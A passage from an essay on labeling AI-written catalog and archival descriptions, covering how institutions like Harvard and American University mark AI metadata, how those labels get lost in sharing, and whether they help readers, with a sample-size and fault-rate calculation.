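Shared labels also require institutions to cooperate, which may be difficult. *Archivists in the Loop* (Courtney, Farrell and Johnston, 2026) reports on the themes and recommendations of a June symposium where thirty practitioners, scholars and technologists discussed AI in archival reference work. In an account of the event for the Rockefeller Archive Center, one participant wrote that archives lack the "connective tissue" to work across organizations. Grants used to support such work, but much of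 that money is gone.

### Whether labels survive copying

According to Harvard's guidance, a new record from Alma's assistant is labeled "AI generated" on screen only until the cataloger saves it. When the assistant adds to an existing record, its additions appear in color until the record is saved. By default, the software keeps the library's own data and adds machine-written fields to it, according to Ex Libris' *The AI Metadata Assistant in the Metadata Editor*. A saved record can therefore mix human and machine text that looks the same on screen.

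At Harvard, the assistant also adds a note to the record, and staff can identify AI records through the software's reports and version history. A special field keeps new AI records out of WorldCat until a cataloger has reviewed them, but they appear in Harvard's own public catalog unless staff suppress them.

Harvard tells catalogers to verify everything the assistant added and remove its note before sharing a record. Harvard seems to treat the note as meaning "not yet verified", so it no longer applies after review. This rule is reasonable if reviewers catch nearly all errors. If they don't, other libraries receive the remaining errors with no sign that a model was involved. Harvard also sends most records to OCLC only once, so a later correction may not reach the shared copy. These steps are still a draft, and we can't tell from the guidance how many records have lost their notes this way.

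American University, by contrast, keeps the notice after review. A portal that combined records from both universities would show a notice on American University's reviewed records but not on Harvard's, even if staff had checked both equally well.

Labels can also be lost by accident. Murray and Sternfeld write that by the 2010s, as digital collections spread through portals and social media, metadata often became separated from the content. The content's provenance stayed accurate inside the archive but was invisible elsewhere. Simple Dublin Core, a common format for sharing records with portals, makes this likely because none of its fifteen elements is for the origin of the description. A label kept in a separate local field therefore has no matching element in that format.

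The most durable option is probably to put a short marker in the description itself, such as "[Machine-written, not reviewed]". This is clumsy, but the marker stays with the text when software copies the whole description. It can still be deleted, and it is lost when the description is paraphrased.

A technical alternative is to keep the provenance in a record that nobody can change undetected. From 2017 to 2019, the ARCHANGEL project, whose partners included the UK National Archives, tested a shared ledger that stored digital signatures of files along with archivists' notes and version information. According to Murray and Sternfeld, it worked on a small video collection but needed several institutions with enough staff and equipment to run it. The ledger would help only readers who suspected an error and looked up the file's recorded history.

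### Whether labels help readers

A label can change what readers do only if they notice it, understand it and can act on it. American University's pilot measured the quality of Seeklight's metadata but not how readers responded to the notice. In *First Impressions*, AI summaries influenced participants who distrusted them, although a researcher about to cite a record may be more careful than someone reading product reviews.

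An archive could test this on its own website. It could show some visitors the general notice and others a specific note like the one in the 1911 example, then count how many open the scan before they answer a question about the item. If 20 percent did so with the general notice, detecting a rise to 30 percent would take about 290 people per group, using the usual thresholds for statistical significance and power:

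n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

A specific note can also give readers more information, whether or not they use it. Suppose 9 percent of a model's 100,000 descriptions are faulty, and staff review 40,000 of them and correct 80 percent of the faults they contain. The fault rate is then 1.8 percent among the reviewed descriptions, 9 percent among the rest, and about 6 percent overall. If every description has the same notice, readers can only apply the overall rate to each one. If the notes distinguish reviewed from unreviewed descriptions, readers can tell which group has five times the fault rate.

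The warning "May not be 100% accurate" is also true of every catalog that people have written. It doesn't show readers where to be careful, and it leaves the checking to them. That is acceptable for a digitized poster, because a reader can look at the image and email a correction. It is much less fair when the record is closed for privacy reasons or in a box on another continent. In those cases only the archive's staff can compare the description with its source, so they should review the description before publication or limit it to facts they can support.

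A general notice is still better than none, and staff can add it to thousands of records at once with very little effort. An archive that can't yet document every statement could start with the notice and a batch number, then add the review status of each field as its software allows.
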